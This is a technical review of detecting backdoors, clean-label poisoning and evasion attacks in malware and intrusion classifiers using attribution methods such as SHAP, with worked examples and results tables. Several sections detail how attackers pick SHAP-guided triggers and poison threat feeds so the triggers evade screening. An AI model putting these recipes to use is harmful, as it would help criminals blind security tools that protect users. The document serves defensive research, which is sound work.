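# Using explanations to detect backdoors, poisoned data and adversarial inputs in malware and intrusion classifiers

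## Attacks on security classifiers and what an explanation can reveal about them

Security companies use machine-learning classifiers, trained on large collections of labelled examples, to decide whether a file or network connection is malicious. Attackers can disguise a malicious file so that the trained classifier labels it benign, or they can tamper with the training examples to give the classifier a hidden weakness.

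An attribution method scores each input feature by how much it pushed a single verdict towards malicious or benign. Researchers developed these methods to help people understand individual predictions. Defenders can also search the scores for signs of tampering.

### From a file to a verdict

A feature extractor first turns the file into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model maps the vector to a score, and any file that scores above a threshold the operator picks counts as malicious.

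Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, published a dataset of 1.1 million Windows executables that a great deal of later research uses. It includes 300,000 malicious and 300,000 benign training files. The extractor reads each file without running it and records its size, header fields, imported functions, sections, byte frequencies and simple statistics about its text strings in a vector of 2,351 numbers. Because a file can import any number of functions but the vector's length is fixed, EMBER uses feature hashing, in which a hash function assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 slots. Several functions can share a slot, so a large attribution on a shared slot doesn't identify a particular function.

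Anderson and Roth also trained a baseline model on these vectors with LightGBM, a library for building many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model detected about 93% of the malware in the test set while flagging fewer than 0.1% of the benign files. They call the dataset relatively "easy", which is fair because it excludes borderline files. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors flagged it, and as benign only if none did.

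The current successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It contains 3.2 million files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024, and lengthens the feature vector to 2,568 numbers. Its baseline classifier detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. The dataset also includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first. On those files, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) drops from 0.997 to 0.57, partly because malware is much rarer in that comparison. Older editions remain in use. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on the 2018 edition, whose vectors have 2,381 numbers.

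*Drebin* plays a similar role in Android research. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) gathered 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps and listed every permission, hardware request, sensitive function call and network address that appeared in them, which gave roughly 545,000 features. Each app becomes a vector of that many yes/no values, nearly all of them no. The model is a linear support vector machine, which learns one fixed weight per feature and adds up the weights of the features an app has. It caught 94% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. Because the score is a plain sum, explaining it takes almost no extra computation. Drebin picks the app's features with the largest weights and describes them in sentences, such as a statement that the app requests permission to send text messages. The apps are very old by now. *Android HIV* (2018) dates their collection to between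 August 2010 and October 2012.

Intrusion classifiers usually work on flow records. A flow record summarises one conversation between two machines. It lists the ports and protocol, how long the exchange lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, and often some timing statistics. The resulting vector is short, commonly a few dozen numbers. Many of these numbers depend on each other, which restricts what an attacker can change. For example, total bytes, packet count and average packet size cannot vary independently.

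### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious input until the classifier labels it benign, without changing the classifier itself. The altered input is an adversarial example, which Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* as a minimal modification that causes a model to misclassify.

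Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker inserts or alters samples to change what the model learns. Some poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, and some is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen file. A backdoor is more useful to a criminal than either because the attacker can reuse it on different pieces of malware. The attacker puts the same small set of feature values, the trigger, into many training samples of one class, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. The backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a piece of malware, the model classifies it as benign.

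Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, write this as a pair of conditions. Let F be a cleanly trained classifier and F_b the backdoored one. The attacker wants F_b(x) = F(x) for every clean input x, and F_b(x') = benign for every malicious input x' that carries the trigger. The attacker also wants few poisoned samples and a small trigger, since both make discovery less likely. (Attribution methods can help the attacker choose the trigger, which is the "explanation-guided" part of the title.)

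Attackers can get samples into a security company's training set through threat feeds, which are services where anyone can submit a file for analysis. A competitive malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of samples, and companies get many of them from these feeds. Much of the research on backdoors in image classifiers instead assumes that the victim outsources training or downloads a model that someone else has trained. Severi and colleagues think this assumption fits security companies badly, because those companies are cautious and prefer to keep control of training.

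The submitter doesn't choose the label, though. The service runs a pool of antivirus engines on the file, and the label comes from their verdicts. The number of detections required for a malicious label varies widely between datasets. EMBER required more than 40, Joyce and colleagues require five from unrelated products, and, according to *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* (2021), the Drebin dataset required only two. Whatever the threshold, an attacker who wants uploaded ransomware to be labeled benign needs a large number of engines to miss it at the same time.

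So the attacker uploads benign files that contain the trigger. The engines correctly label them benign, and a model trained on them learns to associate the trigger with benign files. In this clean-label attack, a defender who re-checks every label in the training set will find no mistakes. The idea predates this generation of models. Severi and colleagues credit Newsome and colleagues, who worked on automatic worm detectors, with first suggesting that an attacker could cause failures without controlling labels. The "red herring" attack by Newsome and colleagues led the detector to rely on spurious features, which the real worm then left out.

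### What an attacker can change in a real file

These attacks are harder in practice than in theory, because a classifier works on vectors and an attacker has to produce a working program. Researchers call the set of possible vectors the feature space, and the set of actual files and traffic the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the distinction. A feature mapping φ takes an object z, such as an app, to its vector x = φ(z). In feature space, an attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign. But for software, φ generally has no inverse, so the attacker can't simply convert the ideal vector back into a program, and such a program may not exist.

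A real attack therefore has to satisfy four constraints:

- the attacker must have a way to make the change automatically (adding code is often possible where removing it is not);
- the program must keep its behaviour, including its malicious behaviour;
- the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the change must survive routine processing, such as a tool that strips unused code.

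Meeting these constraints also changes other features. To add one function call, the attacker may also have to add valid parameters and import a library, and each addition changes the feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write the resulting vector as x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. The side effects may raise or lower the malware score, and for software the attacker generally can't compute their effect in advance.

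The constraints greatly reduce an attacker's options. When Severi and colleagues built a tool to plant triggers in real Windows files, they excluded every hashed feature, which left 35 of EMBER's 2,351 features. After they dropped features that depend on several others, 17 remained. In a sandbox test of files that the tool had modified successfully, benign files always kept their benign label, but only 61 to 66% of the malware still behaved maliciously. On Android, they only added permissions and hardware requests.

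Such attacks are still practical. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded the Drebin classifier by transplanting slices of code from benign apps into malicious ones, which took a few minutes per app on average. But if a defence has been tested only against edited feature vectors, the tests may have included attacks that no real file could carry out, and may have missed the side effects of modifying real files.

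### How an attribution divides up a verdict

Drebin's explanations work because its model is a sum of feature weights. In tree-based models and neural networks, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, so dividing credit for a prediction among features takes more care. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the credit using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory.

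Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who turn up that day. How much of the profit should go to employee i? Take every possible group that lacks i, see how much the profit rises when i joins, and average the rises with suitable weights. With D as the full set of employees, the formula is

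$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

For a classifier, the employees are features, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The weights give the average rise in output from adding a feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

In this example, a malware score depends on two features, A and B. The score is v(none) = 0.1 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 0.3 when only B is known, and 0.9 when both are known. The features can be revealed in two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half.

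- Feature A adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it comes after B. The average is 0.5.
- Feature B adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes after A. The average is 0.3.

The attributions sum to 0.8, the difference between the starting score of 0.1 and the final score of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Together, A and B raise the score by 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and each is credited with half of that extra. This matters for backdoors because a trigger may consist of several values that have little effect individually but a large effect in combination, and Shapley values spread the joint effect over all of them.

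In Severi and colleagues' convention, a positive attribution pushes the prediction towards malware and a negative one pushes it towards benign. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. A missing feature can therefore have an attribution too. For example, if most apps have some harmless-looking permission and this one lacks it, the absence pushes the prediction towards malware.

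To use the formula, the analyst must fill in substitute values for absent features, because a model has no built-in way to represent them. Chen and colleagues show that different substitutes give different attributions for the same prediction. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so nobody evaluates the sum directly for 2,351 features.

### Why a manipulated input should have an odd explanation

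An input's attribution pattern is the vector of its attributions. The defences all rest on the hypothesis that a manipulated input gets its label for unusual reasons, so its attribution pattern should look unusual even when its label does not.

Suppose a backdoored classifier labels both an ordinary calculator program and a piece of ransomware carrying a trigger as benign. The attribution patterns for the two files look very different. The calculator's label probably rests on many modest contributions towards benign from features such as its imports and size. The ransomware still has the features that normally give ransomware away, and these contribute strongly towards malicious, but a handful of trigger features outweigh them.

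A poisoned training file is harder to detect, because it is benign and the classifier would probably label it benign even without the trigger. Explanations might still reveal the poisoning if they show how much the trigger contributes to the label, and that the same few feature values contribute heavily across hundreds or thousands of otherwise unrelated files.

Severi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that knowing which features a model relies on tells a defender where to look. They ran an isolation forest, which flags points that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest, on a training set with 6,000 poisoned files. Using all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Using only the 32 features that mattered most to the model, it found every poisoned file, at least for triggers whose values the attacker had picked independently of each other. The algorithm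 used feature values, not attributions, so this isn't a direct test.

The same experiments also show how the hypothesis can fail. When the attacker built the trigger from combinations of values that many benign files already share, the restricted isolation forest removed only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files from the LightGBM training set. The classifier's reasons for labelling such a file look ordinary. False alarms are just as easy to produce, because legitimate software varies so much that many harmless files will have strange explanations. A capable attacker may also tamper with the explanation itself, and Baniecki and Biecek catalogue a range of methods for doing so.

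### Where a defender can look

The defender can first look for an attack in the training data. Doing this with explanations requires the samples, their labels and a trained model for computing attributions. The last requirement is a little awkward because the model has usually learned from the suspect data. Severi and colleagues also assume that the defender has a small set of trusted, labelled files, which seems reasonable for a security company. If the screening works, the defender can delete the poisoned samples and retrain before any customer runs the backdoored model. Screening doesn't strictly need attributions. Cretu and colleagues had earlier cleaned network traffic training data by training many small models on portions of it and combining their outputs by vote.

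A company that bought its classifier, or no longer has the training data, can examine the trained model for a backdoor. It needs the model's parameters, or at least unlimited query access, as well as some clean inputs. The usual method is to search for a single small change that makes the classifier label many malicious inputs as benign, because a planted trigger would have this effect. This examination reveals little about evasion attacks, which don't rely on a planted trigger.

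Finally, a defender can examine incoming inputs as the classifier labels them. This requires the running model, a reference collection of attribution patterns from inputs known to be normal, and enough computing time to explain each new file or flow as it arrives. Evasion can be detected only at this stage. A backdoor may also be detected, but only once the attacker uses it. Every false alarm delays a legitimate file or connection.

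### How to score the attacker and the defender

Attack success rate is the share of triggered or altered malicious inputs that the attacked classifier labels benign. The rate depends on which inputs are counted. Severi and colleagues count only malware that the classifier detected before the attack, so that its ordinary misses don't count as attack successes. They report accuracy on triggered malware, so 59% accuracy means a 41% attack success rate.

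Poison recall is the share of poisoned training samples that a screening method removes. False-positive rate is the share of clean items that a test wrongly flags. Security papers use the second term both for the share of benign files that a classifier labels malicious and for the share of clean samples that a screening method labels poisoned, so readers may need to check which one a paper reports.

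Recall means little without the false-positive rate. Severi and colleagues tested three screening methods against a backdoor in the LightGBM model, with 6,000 poisoned files among roughly 300,000 clean benign ones. Before screening, the attack succeeded 41% of the time. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Screening method | Poison recall | Clean benign files removed | Attack success afterwards |
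|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 100% | 3.7% | 1% |
| HDBSCAN (density-based clustering) | 64% | 34% | 26% |
| Spectral signatures (outliers along the main direction of variation) | 16% | 15% | 29% |

Spectral signatures removed 16% of the poisoned files and 15% of the others, which made it about as effective as deleting files at random. The clustering method did better than chance, but it removed a third of the clean benign files, and the attack still worked on about a quarter of the triggered malware. The few thousand poisoned files that remained were evidently enough to preserve much of the backdoor's effect.

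## Computing attributions that a detector can rely on

A detector that searches attributions for signs of tampering is affected by how those attributions are computed. The same classifier and file can yield quite different attributions depending on the attribution method, the values that stand in for missing features, how the extractor encodes the file, and sometimes the random seed.

### Choosing a method

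For tree-based classifiers such as the EMBER baseline, TreeSHAP is the usual choice. It calculates exact Shapley values from the splits of every tree, given a rule for missing features, without random sampling. It needs the trees themselves, so a customer who can only submit files and read scores can't use it.

KernelSHAP and LIME need only the classifier's scores. Both make many altered copies of an input by switching off random subsets of its features, score each copy with the classifier, and fit a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, while KernelSHAP uses a weighting that makes the coefficients Shapley values (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*).

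With a neural network, the defender can use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. Raw gradients are very cheap, but they only describe tiny changes. If a feature has already pushed the score close to its maximum, its gradient will be near zero even though it mattered a great deal. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x' to the actual input x:

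$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The resulting attributions sum to the difference between the two scores. DeepLIFT has a similar aim, but it compares the network's internal activations on the input with those on a reference input, in a single backward pass. These methods don't work directly on boosted trees, because a boosted tree model's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

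Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, ran several of these methods on neural networks for five security datasets. The times below are for explaining the whole test set of a Windows malware dataset on a laptop. The overlap is the share of top-10 features shared by two runs with different seeds, and the ranges cover all five datasets.

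| Method | Access needed | Time | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | The trees | Not tested | Not tested |
| SHAP estimated by sampling | Scores only | 1,872 s | 0.17–0.77 |
| LIME | Scores only | 357 s | 0.12–0.56 |
| Raw gradients | Network parameters | 1.5 s | 1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Network parameters | 21 s | 1.0 |

An overlap of 0.17 means that fewer than two of the ten "most important" features stayed in the top ten when the seed changed. The problem is with sampling, not SHAP itself. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) report perfect repeatability for SHAP on three kinds of intrusion classifier, because their SHAP computations were deterministic. On XGBoost, another library for boosted trees, one explanation took about 0.1 milliseconds. Fixing the seed of a sampled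 method also gives perfect repeatability, but only hides the error, since a different seed would have given a different pattern that was just as likely to be right.

Published comparisons disagree about which explanation method is best. Warnecke and colleagues tested six methods on four security systems and preferred Integrated Gradients and LRP, a related backward-pass method. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) ranked DeepLIFT first on real alerts from a university's security team. For Android malware, *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) favoured LIME and found it stable. It measured stability as agreement across nearly identical models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers using 8 to 11 neighbours, rather than across repeated runs of LIME on one model.

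TreeSHAP for tree models and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for neural networks seem like sensible defaults, mostly because they are fast and add no sampling noise. KernelSHAP and LIME are for defenders who can't access the model's internals.

### Choosing the reference data

SHAP needs reference files to supply values for missing features, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT need at least one reference input. The attributions then explain why a file's score differs from the reference score, so they depend on which reference is used.

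A linear model might give a weight of 2 to a yes/no feature that a file has. The feature's attribution is this weight times the difference between the feature's value in the file, which is 1, and its average across the reference files. If 10% of the reference files have the feature, its attribution is 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. If 90% have it, the attribution is 0.2, so the same feature in the same file looks unimportant.

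Attributions computed against many reference files are averages. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that computing SHAP values against one reference at a time and averaging them approaches the correct values for the whole distribution. A small sample therefore gives a noisy average. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) finds that larger reference sets give more consistent values and rankings. It suggests a pilot run with about 100 samples to estimate how much computation is needed, but doesn't identify an optimal size.

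The composition of the reference set can matter too. According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference set makes a negligible difference if it matches the model's training distribution, but a large one if someone skews it. Defenders can easily create a mismatch by accident, for example if their trusted files are newer than the training data or come from a single customer.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT commonly use a zero vector as the default reference input, which is odd for security data because no executable has zero size and no header. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced it with a real training example close to the decision threshold. They altered flows with gradient-based attacks, repaired any broken protocol rules, and measured how closely the attributions before and after pointed in the same direction (1 is identical, 0 is unrelated). For DeepLIFT, where they changed only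 the reference, average similarity rose from −0.02 to 0.45.

When a defender screens for poison, the reference files may themselves be poisoned. In the LightGBM experiment by Severi and colleagues, poisoned files would make up about 2% of a random benign reference set. On a linear model, this would shrink a yes/no trigger feature's attribution by only about 2%, assuming clean files lack the feature. The attribution would shrink far more if the reference files came from a small cluster in which poisoned files are common, so a trusted reference set is worth having if the defender can get one.

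### Duplicated and hashed features

Many features in a malware vector measure nearly the same thing. For example, a packed file (one whose code is compressed or encrypted until it runs) has unusual byte frequencies, high entropy and few readable strings. SHAP divides credit among such features differently depending on how it fills in the values it treats as missing. Interventional SHAP takes these values from reference files without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP uses values that are plausible given the known features.

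Suppose a classifier reads a single feature, A. Its average score is 0.3, and it gives a score of 0.9 to a file with a high value of A. The feature extractor also records B, an exact copy of A that the classifier never reads.

| Features known | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The columns differ only in the row for B alone. Under the conditional rule, knowing B reveals A, so B alone raises the score to 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after B. Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.3, and B also gets 0.3. Under the interventional rule, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.

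An even split can also arise when half the trees in a model use A and the other half use B. Both rules would then assign 0.3 to each feature, and this time the attributions would match what the model uses.

Either way, a detector that flags any single attribution above 0.5 would catch the feature only when it has no duplicate. The attributions of the feature and its duplicate still total 0.6, so a simple remedy is to sum attributions over groups of related features. Interventional SHAP seems better for finding a trigger, since it assigns zero attribution to features the model doesn't use.

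Feature hashing can put several functions in the same slot, and they then share a single attribution. To find out which function is responsible, the defender has to go back to the file and list the functions that hash to that slot. If a rare trigger function shares a slot with a very common one, the slot may not look unusual.

### Does SHAP explain malware at all?

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that this dependence between features undermines SHAP for malware in general. Their objection is that even correctly calculated Shapley values need not reflect what makes a file malicious, because they are the solution to a game that the analyst defines by choosing the players, the reference data and the rule for absent features.

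Conditional SHAP provably divides a feature's credit by m when the feature has m interchangeable copies, as in the example above, where m = 2. It can also credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature correlates with one the model uses, and the sign of that credit can flip when the dataset changes. Interventional SHAP avoids these problems, but it mixes features from different files, so it evaluates the model on combinations that no real executable could have.

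Mohseni and colleagues measured the dependence between feature groups in three Windows malware datasets. In EMBER's 2018 edition and in BODMAS, a similar collection, byte frequencies, entropy and strings overlapped heavily. In EMBER2024, the main pattern was that some groups, such as headers and imports, were informative mostly in combination. They then added exact copies of features to the 2018 data and measured how the attributions changed. With one copy of each of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their attribution, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. When they added up to 100 duplicates, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost, where it varied much more. The formula predicts a far larger loss with many copies of the same feature. They say the loss levels off because LightGBM uses few of the extra copies.

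That explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the detector as fixed, because a model chooses which copies to split on during training. If they retrained it on the enlarged data, some of the lost credit may reflect a real change in which columns the model uses, as with the trees that use A and B equally. The proofs don't depend on this, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the close match with 50% suggests.

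The result is also less worrying for a detector than for an analyst. The originals' total attribution was 4.08 at first. Afterwards, the originals and their copies totalled 4.32, so summing over each pair would have recovered the initial total to within 6%.

### Explanations from impossible traffic

Unrealistic queries are also a problem for intrusion classifiers, where they are easier to define because network protocols have explicit rules. A flow's maximum packet length can't be below its mean, and a flow that doesn't use TCP can't have TCP flags. LIME and SHAP freely break such rules when they switch features off. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this domain blindness. They prove that a method which queries only rule-abiding flows gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on those flows. Without that restriction, explanations can depend on how a model behaves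 on traffic that will never occur.

They then built versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT that follow the rules to varying degrees, and compared each with its standard version on four intrusion datasets and three classifier families. Standard LIME appeared perfectly repeatable in six of the twelve settings, where the rule-aware version averaged only 0.575. In the other six, the rule-aware version was more repeatable every time, raising the average from 0.31 to 0.58. The average over all twelve settings fell from 0.66 to 0.58, but only because of the six perfect scores, which were implausible for a method based on random sampling.

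They also tested whether features with high attributions had large effects on the score. They replaced the top-ranked features with average values and correlated the size of each attribution with the resulting drop. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of the twelve settings, four times from positive to negative. For the neural network, SHAP stayed first at 0.63 and then 0.62, but Integrated Gradients fell from second place to third. Replacing features with averages can itself produce an impossible flow, so the test partly shares the fault it is meant to detect.

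The audit also doesn't count how often the standard methods break a rule. The rule-aware LIME changes both the sampling and the repair step, so it is unclear which change affected the results. The random seeds and data splits aren't reported either. Following the rules also makes explanations slower. The time per explanation rose from around 0.1 seconds to 1.7 seconds for LIME, and from 0.1 milliseconds to 2 seconds for SHAP on XGBoost, which is too slow to check every flow on a busy network.

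### Input features or hidden neurons

A defender can also attribute a neural network's output to its internal neurons. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the neurons in the last layer before the output of image classifiers. They reasoned that these neurons represent higher-level features than pixels do. A second network, trained on these values, separated normal from adversarial images with an AUC of about 0.97, so it would rank a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one about 97% of the time. It also did well on types of attack missing from its training data.

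It isn't clear how much SHAP contributed to this. The step from the last hidden layer to a class's raw score is a weighted sum, so a neuron's SHAP value for that score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. A detector trained directly on activations might do nearly as well. Fidel and colleagues cite published figures for an earlier detector of that kind, but they come from a different set of attacks.

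Neuron attributions also have practical problems for malware. Boosted trees have no neurons, so the defender would have to train a neural network as a stand-in, and a file that fools the trees may not fool the network. A neuron doesn't correspond to anything in a file, so removing a trigger or showing an analyst what happened requires attributions to input features. Neurons are still worth trying if the defender only wants to raise an alarm.

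### Faithful attributions and useful ones

Papers on this subject often conflate two requirements for attributions. An analyst who reads explanations needs attributions to be faithful, meaning that the features they rank highly are the ones driving the classifier's output. A detector needs only that attribution patterns differ consistently between clean and manipulated inputs, which can hold even if the attributions are wrong about every individual feature.

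*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, across 1,000 test images, absolute SHAP values had a clearly different distribution for adversarial images than for clean ones. This difference is enough to build a detector on, but it doesn't show the stronger property, that any pixel's SHAP value was correct. The 97% result of Fidel and colleagues also supports detection without showing that the attributions were correct.

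Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a poisoned file may look ordinary, as with the triggers that Severi and colleagues built from common feature values.

If attributions separate tampered inputs from clean ones but aren't faithful, the defender can detect an attack but can't rely on the attributions to explain it. The top-ranked features may not be the trigger, so removing them from the training data might leave the backdoor in place. An analyst can't use the explanation to identify a false alarm. Because nobody knows why the attributions differ, the difference may disappear when the defender retrains the classifier or changes the reference data, so the defender has to measure it again each time. I expect many published detectors to have these problems, because their papers report detection rates but no faithfulness test.

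Kalakoti and colleagues asked analysts to name five features that should decide whether an alert is important, and counted it in a method's favour if it ranked those features highly. This test is reasonable when the classifier is sound. But when a classifier is backdoored, a faithful explanation of a triggered input should differ from what analysts expect, so agreement with experts isn't enough to show that a method is reliable.

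### Classifiers that explain themselves

Shreekumar and colleagues build the explanation into the classifier itself, a neural network called XSEC. During training, XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns stored as vectors. It also learns a mask for each prototype that selects a small set of input features. To classify a file, XSEC applies every mask, encodes the selected features, and measures how close each result is to its prototype. These similarity scores alone determine the class. To explain the decision, XSEC adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes for that class, weighted by similarity.

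XSEC's average accuracy across the five datasets was 97.33%. The ordinary networks that Shreekumar and colleagues compared it with averaged about 98.2%, calculated from the published figures. The gap was wider for false positives, which matter to a security company. On phishing sites, XSEC's false-positive rate was 7.1%, against 3.8% for the ordinary networks. Its explanations are identical from run to run and took 6.6 seconds on the Windows malware test set, much less than SHAP or LIME but more than raw gradients. They also did fairly well in tests that kept only the top-ranked features, transplanted them into another sample or randomised them, although a simpler method that blanks out features one at a time did best in the randomisation test.

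Even so, an XSEC explanation is only partly transparent. The masks show which features go into a comparison, but the encoder that processes them is an ordinary neural network.

Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC under attack, but only on the phishing data. The strongest attack on its predictions succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 84% for an older prototype-based design. Under another attack, which tried to change the explanation while keeping the prediction, XSEC's explanations kept a similarity of 0.75 to the originals, compared with 0.13 for LIME's. They say these results don't establish robustness against attacks designed for XSEC, and they didn't test poisoning or backdoors. Poisoning is the more interesting case because a backdoor might show up as a strange mask that a defender could find by reading twenty masks, though it might equally well be hidden in the encoder.

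### Checks to run before building a detector

The repeatability check takes the least work. The defender explains a few hundred inputs twice with different seeds, then compares how much the patterns differ between runs with how much they differ between clean and manipulated inputs. If the two differences are similar, the detector will mostly learn noise, and the defender needs more samples or a deterministic method.

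The next check is how much the attributions depend on the reference set. A defender can start with about 100 trusted files, then repeat the computation with other samples and larger ones until the patterns settle. The defender can then change the composition, for example from benign files only to a mixture, or from last year's files to this month's. The attributions will always shift somewhat, so the defender should check whether the same inputs still stand out.

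A deletion test checks whether attributions are faithful by replacing the top-ranked features with values from real files of the other class. The score should move more than it does after replacing the same number of features at random. Dependent values should change together, both to keep the altered input possible and because deleting only one of two duplicates may not change the score if the model can use the other. If attributions fail this test but pass the other two, the defender can still use them to raise an alarm, but shouldn't use them to decide which features make up a trigger.

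## Backdoors planted through correctly labelled training files

An attacker who uploads benign files to a threat feed can't choose their labels, but can choose which files to alter, which features carry the trigger, and what values those features take. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to pick the features and values, and much of the later research on malware backdoors builds on their attack or uses it for comparison.

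### Choosing a trigger with SHAP

If a classifier hardly uses a feature, poisoned files with an unusual value for that feature are unlikely to change what the classifier learns. Severi and colleagues therefore add up each feature's SHAP values over the whole training set. The sum of the absolute values measures the feature's overall importance, and the sum of the signed values shows which class it tends to favour.

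The attacker can then choose the trigger's values in two ways. The first is to place the trigger where there is very little data. Few clean files there contradict the poisoned ones, so the model can learn to classify that region as benign with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the attacker picks each value separately, so the combination may never occur in real software. The second, called the Combined strategy, copies a set of values that many real benign programs already share.

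Trigger values chosen separately quickly become conspicuous as more are combined. Suppose each value occurs in 10% of 300,000 benign files, independently of the others. About 3,000 files would match a two-value trigger, 300 a three-value trigger, and three a five-value trigger. In the EMBER data, triggers with separately chosen values matched no clean files after three or four features, while triggers whose values were chosen together still matched hundreds or thousands with up to 32 features.

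Blending in weakens the attack, because nearby clean files offset the effect of the poisoned ones on the model. When the attacker could choose any eight features and poison 6,000 files (1% of the training data), the best separately chosen trigger hid 97% of the malware that the LightGBM model would otherwise have detected, compared with 76% for the Combined trigger. With 16 features, every strategy exceeded 99.8%, so an attacker who can edit any feature loses very little effectiveness by using a trigger that blends in.

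The attacker doesn't need the victim's model to choose the trigger. Severi and colleagues used SHAP values from a neural network to choose a 16-feature trigger, and accuracy on triggered malware still fell by about 82% when they used it against LightGBM.

### The price of keeping files working

These figures are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in benign files. The tool for altering real Windows programs could control only 17 features, such as version numbers, the timestamp, the file size, and counts of certain sections and web addresses. With this limit and the same 1% poisoning rate, attack success on LightGBM dropped to between 41% and 44% when the values were chosen separately, and to 17% with the Combined trigger. Poisoning 2% of the training data restored most of the lost success.

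The tool also failed to add the LightGBM trigger to 25 of 100 benign files, and over 90% of failures happened because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. Of 100 malware samples, 47 received the trigger and still behaved maliciously in the sandbox. These failures are a minor obstacle for the attacker, because a feed has plenty of other files to choose from.

The Combined strategy also worked on other formats under similar restrictions. About 79% of malicious PDFs containing the trigger evaded a classifier at a 1.5% poisoning rate, and about 57% of Android malware containing the trigger evaded the Drebin model at a 2% rate.

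### Three ways to screen the feature values

Severi and colleagues tested three screening methods that later papers still use as baselines. They ran all three only on files labelled benign, using the 32 most important features.

Isolation Forest splits the data on randomly chosen features, so restricting it to important ones makes a split much more likely to use part of the trigger. With all 2,351 features, fewer than 1% of splits would use one of the 17 editable ones. If all 17 are among the 32 most important, more than half would. This fits the earlier result that Isolation Forest found only about 1% of the poison when it used every feature. With the full feature sets for the other file types, it found 0% of the poison in Android apps and 12.5% in PDFs.

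HDBSCAN looks for dense clusters, since poisoned files share the trigger values and so should sit close together. It then removes files with a probability that depends on how well separated their cluster is. Spectral signatures finds the main direction along which the files vary and removes the 15% that score highest on it, so it discards about 45,000 clean files regardless of the attack.

The earlier table covered a trigger made of rare values, and the next covers two other triggers on the same LightGBM model, again with 6,000 poisoned files. The "weak-influence" trigger sets important features to values that have little effect on the score in the original data.

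| Trigger | Screening method | Poisoned files removed | Clean benign files removed | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-influence | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 44%, 1% |
| Weak-influence | HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 44%, 29% |
| Weak-influence | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 44%, 33% |
| Combined | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 17%, 16% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 17%, 16% |
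| Combined | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 17%, 21% |

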